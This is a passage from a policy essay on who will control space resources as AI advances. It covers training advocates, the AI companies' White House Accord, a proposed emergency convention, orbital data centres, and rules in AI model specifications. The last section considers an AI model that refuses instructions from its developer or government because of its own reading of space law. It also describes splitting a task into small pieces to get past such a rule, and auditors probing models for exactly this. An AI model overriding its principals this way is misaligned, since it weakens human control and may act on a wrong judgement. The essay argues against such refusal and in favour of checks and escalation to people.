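Training is more flexible than a treaty or a licence condition. Someone who understands both space law and AI could work on a mining licence in 2028 and an emergency convention on AI in 2031. But training affects who gets space resources only if that person ends up in a position to influence decisions about them.

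### From a course to a decision

A newcomer has to be recruited, learn enough about space law and AI to be useful, and then get a relevant post or earn the trust of somebody who has one. They also have to still be there when the decision comes up, which may be at a few days' notice.

Many recruits so far have come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* calls on the movement to put more people to work on neglected parts of the transition to advanced AI, including space governance. These recruits tend to know more about AI than about space.

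People can be trained quickly. GovAI, which researches AI governance and trains people for it, runs three-month full-time fellowships. A record 74 people took part in 2025, and alumni of its programmes joined employers including the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute that year. In the space field, the Secure World Foundation (2026) opened applications for its research fellowships in April and announced a fellow at the end of July. The previous year's fellows presented their findings in February (Secure World Foundation, *SWF to host webinar on 2025 Space Sustainability Research Fellows findings*). If the 2026 round keeps to that timetable, it will take about ten months from the call for applications to the results.

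A first policy post or government fellowship typically lasts one or two years, and newcomers often need the first few months to learn how the office works. A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and usually five or more in the United States.

Careers that combine the two subjects have taken even longer to build. Forethought's *Chase Hamilton*, a staff profile, describes a lawyer who finished a philosophy degree in 2016 and a law degree in 2021, then advised technology companies on space law and export controls before joining Forethought. Stone entered the field as a doctoral student in astrobiology, according to Forethought's *Jordan Stone*. So a law degree is useful but not essential, at least for research.

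People may not need an official post to get close to a decision. Shotwell's commission, for example, influenced the UN Charter from outside government. 80,000 Hours thinks becoming known as an outside expert could be quicker and less risky than trying to become a country's diplomat at COPUOS. Even someone who got that post would probably spend much of their time on subjects unrelated to space.

Holding the post can still matter a great deal. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a virologist and Soviet deputy health minister, presented the World Health Assembly with a plan to eradicate smallpox. Nobody had pressed him to, and he struggled to convince his own party, but the disease was gone by 1977. His expertise made the plan credible, and his office let him present it. He also had an easier cause, because no government wanted to keep smallpox.

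### A very small field

In a profile first published in February 2022 and since updated, 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work in space governance, fewer than five of whom research the very long run. Together, those few may have done no more work than one full-time employee.

Stone later estimated that 10 to 15 people work on it from that perspective, equal to about three people working full time, so each spends on average between a fifth and a third of a working week on it. Hiring three more people full time would roughly double the field. The growth from one full-time job to three is approximate, because the first estimate counted researchers and Stone's may include other work.

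Others have tried to build the field before. The Center for Space Governance started soon after the 80,000 Hours profile appeared, aiming to "define and map" it. The Space Futures Initiative set out to bring students and academics together and spread long-term thinking among space professionals. Stone's low estimate suggests that funding full-time work on the subject is much harder than announcing an organisation.

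Forethought has been the main hub recently. It sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), partly to investigate space governance and build the field of people working on such issues. According to Manifund's *Research on how to navigate the transition*, Forethought's plans for 2026 included working out what strategy and policy work on space might be worth doing. It also organised a six-month research sprint on space governance, after which Stone and Hamilton announced they were setting up a separate organisation.

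They announced it without a name. They planned to research orbital data centres, military activity beyond Earth orbit and the use of AI to track objects in space. They also planned to bring long-term questions into the existing space policy community, perhaps through a fellowship. Recent work on the subject has appeared under Forethought's name, with pieces in May 2026 on whether companies will really put data centres in space and in September on using superintelligent surveillance to prevent "galactic anarchy".

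Stone expects Forethought to do less research on space once the new organisation is running, so the field will grow by fewer people than the organisation hires. The main gain would be a different audience, since Forethought's readers mostly know about AI, while the new organisation wants to work with space lawyers, companies and officials.

### An invented example: one year of training or five

Suppose the yearly hazard is 10% and an advocate is planning for the next ten years. A year counts as useful if the person has finished training before it begins and the deadline has not arrived by the time it ends. The expected number of useful years is then:

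- Ready after one year: 0.9² + 0.9³ + … + 0.9¹⁰ = 5.0
- Ready after five years: 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷ + … + 0.9¹⁰ = 2.2

The same sum gives these results for other hazards:

| Training time | 2% hazard | 10% hazard | 20% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 4.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

At a 10% hazard, the person who trains for five years needs about 2.3 times as much influence in each useful year to make up for the delay. Much of that disadvantage comes from the ten-year limit, without which they would need only about 1.5 times as much. Even with no risk of a deadline, the limit would leave them five useful years, compared with nine for the person who trains faster.

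The figure is also 1.5 if everything depends on a single negotiation just before the deadline, because the person who trains for one year has a 90% chance of being ready for it and the person who trains for five years has a 59% chance.

Seniority could easily be worth more than either figure. The head of a national delegation probably has far more than 2.3 times the influence of a junior researcher. But five years of study would not make anyone the head of a delegation, and someone with a new law doctorate may enter government at about the same level as someone who joined four years earlier and has been promoted twice. A long course makes sense mainly when a job requires it, as some legal posts do.

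Someone who is already senior can avoid the choice by learning about AI in a few months. Karman Project's *106 space leaders and counting* (2026) announced 15 new fellows, including astronauts, policymakers and staff of several national space agencies, chosen from more than 400 applicants. A week-long course on AI and industrial growth for people like these might achieve more by 2030 than putting the same number of students through doctorates, though it would be harder to get them to attend.

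### Does AI make the expertise cheap?

If AI can answer any question about space law, training people in it may be a waste of time, especially through a doctorate. Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours, just under eight doublings from METR's latest time horizon of 27 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach a 6,000-hour horizon in early 2029, before someone who began a doctorate today could finish it. Progress in law could be slower, because legal answers are harder to check than code.

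Officials can already get much of the basic knowledge of space law from AI models. For example, JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) says that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a satellite's "Launching State" responsible for supervising it. The treaty actually gives that duty to the "appropriate" state, which may be a different country. An official who has never studied space law could use a current model to catch this error in seconds.

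But a model can't sign a mining licence or cast a country's vote at COPUOS, because the law gives those powers to people. That could change, though probably not in every major government before the deadline. Stone argues that the institutions that exist when very advanced AI arrives will be the ones that start using it. If so, the people who already work in them will decide which questions to ask it.

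Trust is also hard to automate, because a minister may prefer the advice of a colleague of ten years to a better answer from a machine. Negotiators may even have a reason to exclude AI. Stone points out that an AI delegate whose truthfulness others could verify would be at a disadvantage against a human who exaggerated their country's needs. But people have quickly come to rely on AI in other work, and a minister who uses it every day may stop asking the colleague for advice.

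Someone also has to judge which advice to follow. SpaceX develops AI as well as rockets, so an official who asked its model whether to restrict SpaceX's mining would have good reason to get a second opinion. If two models disagreed, the official would need to be able to tell whether they differed on the law, on how fast the industry would grow, or on how much poorer countries should get, which more knowledge of treaties would not settle.

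That kind of judgement probably takes months of training rather than years. AI therefore seems to strengthen the case for taking a post early and learning on the job with its help. If AI cut preparation from five years to two, the expected useful years at a 10% annual hazard would rise from 2.2 to 4.2.

### Persuading space lawyers that it could happen

The people who understand space law best often see little reason to discuss very rapid expansion. In September 2024, a workshop near San Francisco brought together space scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs. *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024* (Miller, 2024) lists more than 30 sessions, only two of which had artificial general intelligence in their titles. The Foresight Institute, which co-organised the workshop, specialises in speculative technology, so more conventional space law conferences probably give the subject even less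 attention.

In one of those two talks, Jonas Vollmer of Polaris Ventures argued that human-level AI by 2028 and superintelligence by 2030 could bring large-scale space expansion within decades rather than centuries. He also suggested reserving the solar system for people alive today and leaving most of the rest of space to procedures that could adapt as human values changed. Space lawyers who doubt that expansion could come so soon are unlikely to spend much time on this proposal.

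The audience may be receptive. 80,000 Hours has heard that many people in space law are unusually enthusiastic about new ideas, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. Orbital data centres have also given space lawyers a practical reason to think about AI. JURIST's commentary discusses who has jurisdiction over data on a satellite, and *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) asks who owns data once it leaves Earth. Neither question is about dividing resources, but a lawyer who is already considering a million data-centre satellites is much closer to asking how much sunlight each party may collect.

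Stone and Hamilton's organisation expects to have to explain to this audience why AI is so important and why they should care about people in the distant future. The second argument may be unnecessary, because a lawyer can worry about one company controlling most of the solar system's energy by 2045 without having any view on the distant future.

Arguments about dates should also be avoidable. Space lawyers already plan for unlikely events. American launch companies have to carry insurance based on damage to the public that may have only about a one in ten million chance of occurring. A lawyer who gives rapid expansion a 5% chance within 20 years can still usefully work out what due regard would require of a mine whose output doubled every month. At that pace, a mine producing 1,000 tonnes a year would reach a rate of about four million tonnes a year after twelve months.

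If advocates confidently tell lawyers that industry will be spreading across the Moon by 2032 and it isn't, the lawyers may ignore them in 2035, when it matters. It would be safer to agree on signs to watch for, such as a jump in electricity generation or the first factory that makes most of its own parts, and to ask what the law should do if they appear.

### Wrong posts and empty ones

Well-trained people may end up in jobs with little influence over resources. An American who cares about space might naturally choose NASA, which runs missions but doesn't license private companies. A less prestigious job reviewing payloads at the FAA could matter more. A seat on a COPUOS delegation may also be the wrong job if national leaders and their advisers negotiate the important agreement themselves. Some of the best jobs may be in AI companies and agencies.

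Nobody knows which office will make the decision, so training everyone for the same one would be risky. But with only three full-time people, the field can't cover many offices. Teaching a few well-connected advisers whom several agencies consult may be the best compromise.

People also leave. Parrack, for example, had left his research post by November 2026, according to Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter. In a field this small, losing one full-time person removes about a third of the work. Some who move to AI policy will still be useful. Gustavs Zilgalvis, a founding director of the Center for Space Governance, has specialised in the geopolitics of AI at the think tank RAND, and would be well placed to help if governments ever included space in an AI agreement.

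Turnover can reduce a trained person's useful years as much as slow training does. Suppose that each year after finishing, a trained person has a 20% chance of leaving for work where the training is no use. In the invented example at a 10% hazard, this reduces the useful years of someone ready after one year from 5.0 to 2.2, the same as if training had taken four years longer. For someone ready after five years, useful years fall from 2.2 to 1.2.

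With the same turnover, a person in a key post has a 33% chance of still being there five years later. If two people are trained for the same office and leave independently, the chance that at least one remains is 55%. But a new government might replace both at once, so it would be better to have one in the office and the other at a think tank that the next government will also consult.

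## Links to AI governance: governments, negotiations and companies

An office that deals with AI may well end up deciding who gets space resources. If AI causes a rapid expansion into space, the people who build, regulate and negotiate about AI will probably see it coming first. They may already be meeting, with their leaders' full attention, when COPUOS is still months away from its next session. Advocates could therefore try to give these people a few sentences about space beforehand.

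This approach also depends less on predicting when advanced AI will arrive. A nine-year treaty negotiation is less relevant the sooner that happens, but a space provision in an AI agreement takes effect whenever the agreement does, and governments will probably negotiate faster if AI advances quickly. The drawback is that negotiators have to divide their attention between space and everything else people fear from AI.

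### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed an AI safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, with Elon Musk signing for xAI. SpaceX had bought xAI in February, so the accord includes the company that launches most of the world's satellites. Later accounts, such as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, name SpaceX instead of xAI.

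The Accord has four layers:

- Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

Recent AI governance measures are moving faster than anything at COPUOS. The companies agreed to hire the outside auditors by 31 December, about three months after signing, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A White House task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

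None of the terms Mascellino describes concerns space. The monitoring covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and companies should make sure their models don't break into computer systems. Other AI rules have the same gap. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models names four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company could use AI to take every large asteroid without triggering either the law or the code, since nobody would be hurt and nobody owns the asteroids.

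The Accord does offer a possible opening, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and already monitor models for dangerous abilities. An advocate could ask them to also monitor for the ability to run factories that build more factories with little human help. This seems much more achievable than asking the same companies to agree on the ownership of sunlight. Companies would not have to give anything up, and governments would get some warning of an industrial explosion.

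The Accord creates no legal duties, so even a good term in it would not be legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light one-page pact with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself.

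Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the FCC, is more critical. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, he objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That would be a serious problem for a term on space resources. If SpaceX wrote its own standard for a fair claim to an asteroid, an auditor could confirm compliance without checking whether the standard was fair. The board committee might not help, because Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX and could replace the directors.

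### How fast a government can act

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days. On 12 June, it used export controls to suspend access to them by any foreign national. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government early access to powerful models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), that scheme was voluntary and gave the government no power to approve or block a release.

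The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns. The episode lasted 18 days.

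A power like this could remain useful after launch, when a launch licence does little. Suppose a Luxembourg company's mining robots on the Moon depended on an American model running in a data centre on Earth. The US government could stop the mine years after launch by cutting off access to the model, but only until the company ran its own copy of a good enough model on computers it controlled.

The episode is less encouraging about how governments would use this power, because officials restricted foreigners' access on national security grounds. The US could use the same power to deny other countries the AI they need to build in space, which would increase its lead. An emergency order would very likely be ready before the deadline, but a rule that one official can lift after 18 days would probably not survive strong pressure from the company it restrains.

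The framework for reviewing new models is also secret. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy is somewhat justified when officials are discussing how to attack computer networks, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a promise about space. If the US secretly committed to leaving China some of the Sun's energy, the commitment wouldn't reassure China, and other governments couldn't complain if the US broke it.

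### A one-month convention

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill has proposed a more ambitious venue, an international convention at the start of an intelligence explosion. He describes the note as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to pursue the idea further, but it is one of the few AI governance proposals that put space resources on the agenda.

The plan begins by defining when the intelligence explosion starts. A panel of leading experts would decide whether that point has been reached, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. MacAskill wants the threshold early enough that no country is yet far more powerful than the rest, so that threats to withhold essential equipment or steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are still effective. He also wants it late enough that politicians take the danger seriously and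 negotiators can use very capable AI.

The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for a month once the panel declared that the threshold had been crossed. During that month it would host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. MacAskill thinks the United States would probably still make the final decisions, for reasons of political feasibility.

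The delegates would then draft several treaties. MacAskill lists ten topics they might cover, including limits on AI development, new weapons, protection of democracy, the rights of digital beings, newly valuable resources in space such as solar power, and, last, issues nobody has thought of yet.

Covering ten subjects in 30 days would leave three days for each. The San Francisco conference took two months to finish the UN Charter, after years of preparation. Committees could work on several subjects at once, but leaders would have to settle the hardest questions in all of them, and space would look like one of the least urgent. A president with one hour to give to either biological weapons or asteroids would give it to biological weapons.

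Such a convention is therefore very unlikely to produce a full scheme for dividing the solar system. It is more likely to agree on a short delay. MacAskill suggests that the convention could restrict grabs for space resources to postpone the point of no return. An advocate could prepare two or three sentences that forbid large-scale use of these resources until the parties agree on terms, along with a definition of "large-scale". Delegates could adopt that text in three days, especially if they had seen it before.

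### Would the convention work?

The most obvious problem is that a leading country may not want to pause. If it can have all the power by continuing, a convention only gives others a chance to take some of it. MacAskill replies that pausing would reduce the United States' risk of theft, interruptions to its chip supply and even a pre-emptive attack. He also expects political leaders to feel uneasy about an upheaval that might remove them from power, and thinks they care about more than narrow national interest.

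The first of these replies is the strongest, because it holds even for a selfish leader. It depends on rivals still being able to do real damage, so it weakens with every month the panel waits. The reply based on ideology is hard to rely on when nobody knows who will be president.

Some critics would object that the treaties won't matter because the United States will soon have all the power. MacAskill answers that the United States might choose to keep its promises, or that the treaties could include ways to enforce them, such as requiring that an international collaboration carry out further AI development. The objection is especially serious for space because the leader could have a decade to outgrow everyone else before a promise about solar collectors applies, whereas a promise about AI development applies the next day. An international AI project would help in a way that a separate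 space treaty couldn't, because every member would have access to the AI needed to build in space.

The plan could also fail if AI goes from the threshold to superintelligence in weeks, because whoever controlled it would make the important decisions before delegates arrived. If the change takes decades, ordinary politics could handle it. MacAskill thinks it will most likely take several months or a few years, and suggests that countries could arrange for the pause to start automatically in case it is faster.

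The size of the leader's margin matters for similar reasons. MacAskill expects the leader to be more than a month ahead, but accepts that the plan might fail if it isn't. A country with a two-month lead would lose half of it if its rivals cheated on the month-long pause. Those rivals would also have another month to try to steal the leader's models, although MacAskill expects them to gain more from joining the talks.

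A commenter raised a different worry, that the experts might declare an intelligence explosion that isn't happening, or that everyone might wait for one that never comes while more gradual dangers accumulate. AI companies would lose a month of work to a false alarm, but it would do very little harm in space. Nobody can yet dismantle an asteroid, so a temporary ban on doing so would hardly affect anyone. Waiting is the greater danger, particularly if governments use the future convention as an excuse to do nothing at COPUOS.

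MacAskill regards immediate regulation as the most compelling alternative to the convention, but he prefers the convention because by the time it met, negotiators would know more, have better AI and face less disbelief. He also expects that planning a convention would encourage earlier work, just as drafters often write most of a constitution before the convention meets. For space, the two approaches are fairly compatible, since a prepared text is useful whether governments adopt it now or in an emergency.

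MacAskill favours covering space and the other subjects in one convention, rather than holding separate ones, because they will become urgent at about the same time and affect each other. Combining them also makes trades possible. Suppose guaranteed access to advanced chips would be a gain of 3 for China and a loss of 2 for the United States, while a Chinese promise not to interfere with American satellites would be a gain of 3 for the United States and a loss of 2 for China. Neither government would make its concession alone, but if both do, each has a net gain of 1.

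In a package deal, a dispute over one subject can block all the others. Most people would rather have a treaty that covers biological weapons but not space than no treaty. Advocates should be prepared to drop space if it becomes the last obstacle, and should probably say so early, because negotiators working on AI will be more willing to include a subject they can remove.

### The UN, the summits and the two leading powers

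None of today's international AI forums comes close to such a convention. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is for discussion, so neither can bind a government. Their mandate also excludes military AI. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

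The panel could still serve one narrow purpose, which is to estimate how fast AI and robots might expand industry. An estimate from its experts would give space lawyers a more official source than a few papers from Forethought. The subject is clearly about AI's economic effects, so the panel could take it up without deciding anything about ownership.

Heads of government have also met at AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India since 2023, and Switzerland is due to host the next in 2027. Summit declarations are voluntary, and the American government has made clear that it doesn't want the meetings to produce anything binding. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "the rejection of global governance" as part of the American message at the February summit. A proposal for shared control of the solar system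 would suit this audience poorly, but a pledge to tell other countries about large space projects might be suitable.

The United States and China could agree on a first statement about space without a summit, for example that neither country will try to take the Sun's energy for itself. A reasonable model is what President Biden and President Xi Jinping did in November 2024, when they affirmed in one sentence, with no verification, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, a leader's promise is less reliable when breaking it would bring enormous power.

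A larger bargain could include actual shares of space. Forethought's ForeCast episode on American launch dominance discusses whether the United States could use its lead in space to offset faster industrial growth in China. If it could, the United States could guarantee China a share of space in return for limits on how China used its larger industry on Earth. Each side could also check the other's collectors with telescopes, which is much easier than checking what happens inside an AI data centre.

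Weapons may bring space into the negotiations before resources do. The episode also covers US plans for orbital missile interceptors and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. A Chinese government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would want limits on American activity in orbit, regardless of its views on Dyson swarms. The risk is that exhausted negotiators will reach an agreement on weapons and leave resources for later.

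A deal between two countries would leave out about 190 others. The Outer Space Treaty commits its parties to using space for the benefit of all countries, but two powers that had divided the sunlight equally would have little reason to reopen the deal. They might give up fairly little by including the others from the start. If the value each power places on its share is the square root of the share's size, as in the earlier bargaining model, reserving a fifth of the resources for the rest of the world would reduce each power's share from 50% to 40% but the value of that share by only about 11%. The excluded countries can't force this, so one of the two powers, or an ally with some influence, would have to ask for it.

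### SpaceX becomes an AI company

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion. Musk argued that AI's demand for electricity would outgrow what Earth could comfortably supply, and that the solution was to put solar-powered computers in space. He wrote that in the longer term, factories on the Moon could launch enough AI satellites to capture a noticeable part of the Sun's power.

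Few companies have stated an ambition as directly relevant to resource allocation as SpaceX's. A regulator who treated SpaceX only as a launch company, or only as an AI company, would overlook the other part of its business. The company also has more than one connection to the American military. The South China Morning Post's *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX* lists it among eight companies that agreed to provide AI to the armed forces, with a focus on "lawful" use. A "lawful" use standard would resolve very little for space resources, because governments disagree about which uses are lawful.

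Three days before the merger, SpaceX applied to the FCC for up to a million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, about a hundred times the number operating in low Earth orbit in mid-2025. The FCC accepted the application for review on 4 February and invited public comments. SpaceX also asked the agency to waive its usual deadlines, which require an operator to launch half of its satellites within six years and the rest within nine. Such a waiver could let a company hold its place in the queue for much longer without building anything.

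Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, followed in March with an application for up to 51,600 data-centre satellites, and the start-up Starcloud has also sought permission for up to 88,000. Starcloud had already flown an Nvidia chip in November 2025 and run AI models on it. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In May 2025, the Chinese company ADA Space launched the first 12 satellites of a planned 2,800-satellite computing network.

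These numbers are better read as upper limits than as plans, because applying costs very little compared with building the satellites. But early applicants can gain even from a modest start. The ForeCast episode lists several advantages of industrialising space first: scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve each design, better space robotics, and equipment made from material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Data centres could help secure slots and improve designs almost immediately. They would help with robotics only if companies used robots to assemble or repair them, and would do little for off-world manufacturing as long as every part came from Earth.

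### Will orbital data centres work?

Satellites can shed enough heat through radiators, although the lack of air or water to cool them is the usual technical objection. Suppose a satellite uses 100 kilowatts, and its radiators are at 27 °C, give off heat from both sides and are 90% as effective as a perfect radiator. Each square metre then sheds about 830 watts, so the satellite needs roughly 120 square metres of radiator, ignoring heat that the radiators absorb from the Sun and Earth. That is large, but smaller than the roughly 290 square metres of solar panels it would need at 25% efficiency.

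The number of launches is a bigger problem. Musk's target is 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite. At one tonne each, a million satellites would need 10,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each. If the satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would have to fly 2,000 times a year just to replace them. The American government's goal for 2030 is a little over 1,000 launches and re-entries a year across all companies.

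The cost depends mostly on the price of a launch. A 100-kilowatt satellite would use about 4.4 million kilowatt-hours over five years. At $200 a kilogram, which Google's researchers think is possible by the mid-2030s, launching it would cost $200,000, or about 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $1,500 a kilogram, it would be 34 cents. American factories pay around 8 cents for electricity from the grid, and the price in orbit would have to cover the panels and radiators as well as the launch.

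Cheap power would be a weak reason to put data centres in orbit anyway. Nvidia's chief executive estimated in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre was about $35 billion, or $3.5 million per 100 kilowatts. Five years of grid electricity for 100 kilowatts of chips would cost about $350,000, so even free power would save only a tenth of the price of the chips. Broken chips would also be harder to replace in orbit. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who competes with Musk, called orbital data centres ridiculous under present conditions. Companies might still choose orbit to avoid waiting years for permits and grid connections on Earth.

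Space governance would lose one of its best ways of interesting AI policymakers if orbital data centres fail. Even if they succeed, they would capture little of the Sun's energy. A million 100-kilowatt satellites would collect 100 gigawatts, and reaching 1% of the Sun's output would take about 45 more doublings. The early rules for these satellites could matter more than the satellites, because the first company to build solar collectors around the Sun may well ask for the same treatment.

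### What companies could promise

In its 2020 terms of service for Starlink, its satellite internet business, SpaceX asked customers to recognise Mars as a free planet where no government on Earth has authority. The clause has little legal weight, because the United States would remain responsible under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty for what SpaceX did there. But it shows that a company that writes its own commitments may not write the ones that advocates want.

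A better commitment might resemble the windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise to share its profits if they reached an extraordinary level, such as 1% of world output. Making the promise early is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay. Like a trigger clause, a version for space should be based on power or material instead of profits. For example, the company could promise to reserve a tenth of its collecting capacity beyond Earth orbit for countries that have none.

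Companies can make such promises in months, but speed alone helps only modestly. In the invented example, the two-year national clause scored 0.122 at a 10% yearly hazard. A pledge that took six months would have a 95% chance of being ready in time, so to match the clause it would need about a 13% chance of surviving and then changing what powerful actors do. The clause had a 15% chance, but it carried penalties, and a promise that a board could drop at its next meeting would rarely do that well. A pledge may still be worth seeking, because asking a company takes much less effort than passing a law, and a legislature could later copy the text.

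### What an AI model could refuse

A company could also write its promise into its model specification, which describes how its AI models should behave. Developers train a model on examples and feedback based on the specification, then test whether the model follows it. Some rules take priority over others. In OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, customers cannot override the highest-level rules.

This could matter a lot if AI replaces most workers. Today, anyone planning to take something illegally needs help from engineers, lawyers and managers, some of whom may refuse. If a company's engineers were all AI models, none would refuse unless someone had trained them to.

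Existing specifications for AI models may already cover the most extreme cases. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the economy or military power. Taking over the solar system would presumably qualify. But a model would first have to decide that the attempt was illegitimate, which could be hard because lawyers disagree even about whether a company may own ice taken from the Moon.

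A more specific rule would leave less to judgement. For example, a developer could tell its models not to help anyone take control of an entire planet, moon or large asteroid, or more than 1% of the Sun's output, without broad international agreement. This would still allow ordinary lunar mining, and the model wouldn't need a theory of property to recognise a violation.

But a model might not recognise its own part in such a project. A model designing a gearbox can't tell whether it will go into a research rover or the ten-millionth mining robot. Someone could avoid the rule by giving each model a small piece of the work. The rule would be most effective for models that plan or manage a whole project, because its purpose is harder to hide from them.

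The rule would also have to apply to the right company. If each of the six companies in the Accord had an independent 80% chance of adopting and keeping the rule, the chance that all six would do so would be only 26%. An actor refused by one company's model could switch to another's, or to a model that anyone can download and retrain. SpaceX can use its own models, so promises from five competitors might not restrain it.

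Even if every company agreed, a model that refuses instructions from its developer or government because of its reading of space law would be harder for people to control, and its reading might be wrong. It would be safer for a model to check that a government had authorised a large extraction project, keep a record of what it did and refer doubtful cases to a person outside the project team. This depends on regulators doing their jobs, but the model wouldn't have to replace them.

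Outsiders would need to check that the rule worked, since a company could publish one specification and train its internal models on another. The auditors that companies are hiring under the Accord could give a model a realistic plan for dismantling an asteroid, first whole and then divided into small tasks, and see when it objected. They would need access to the company's internal models as well as those it sells, because a company trying to take the asteroid would use its best model.
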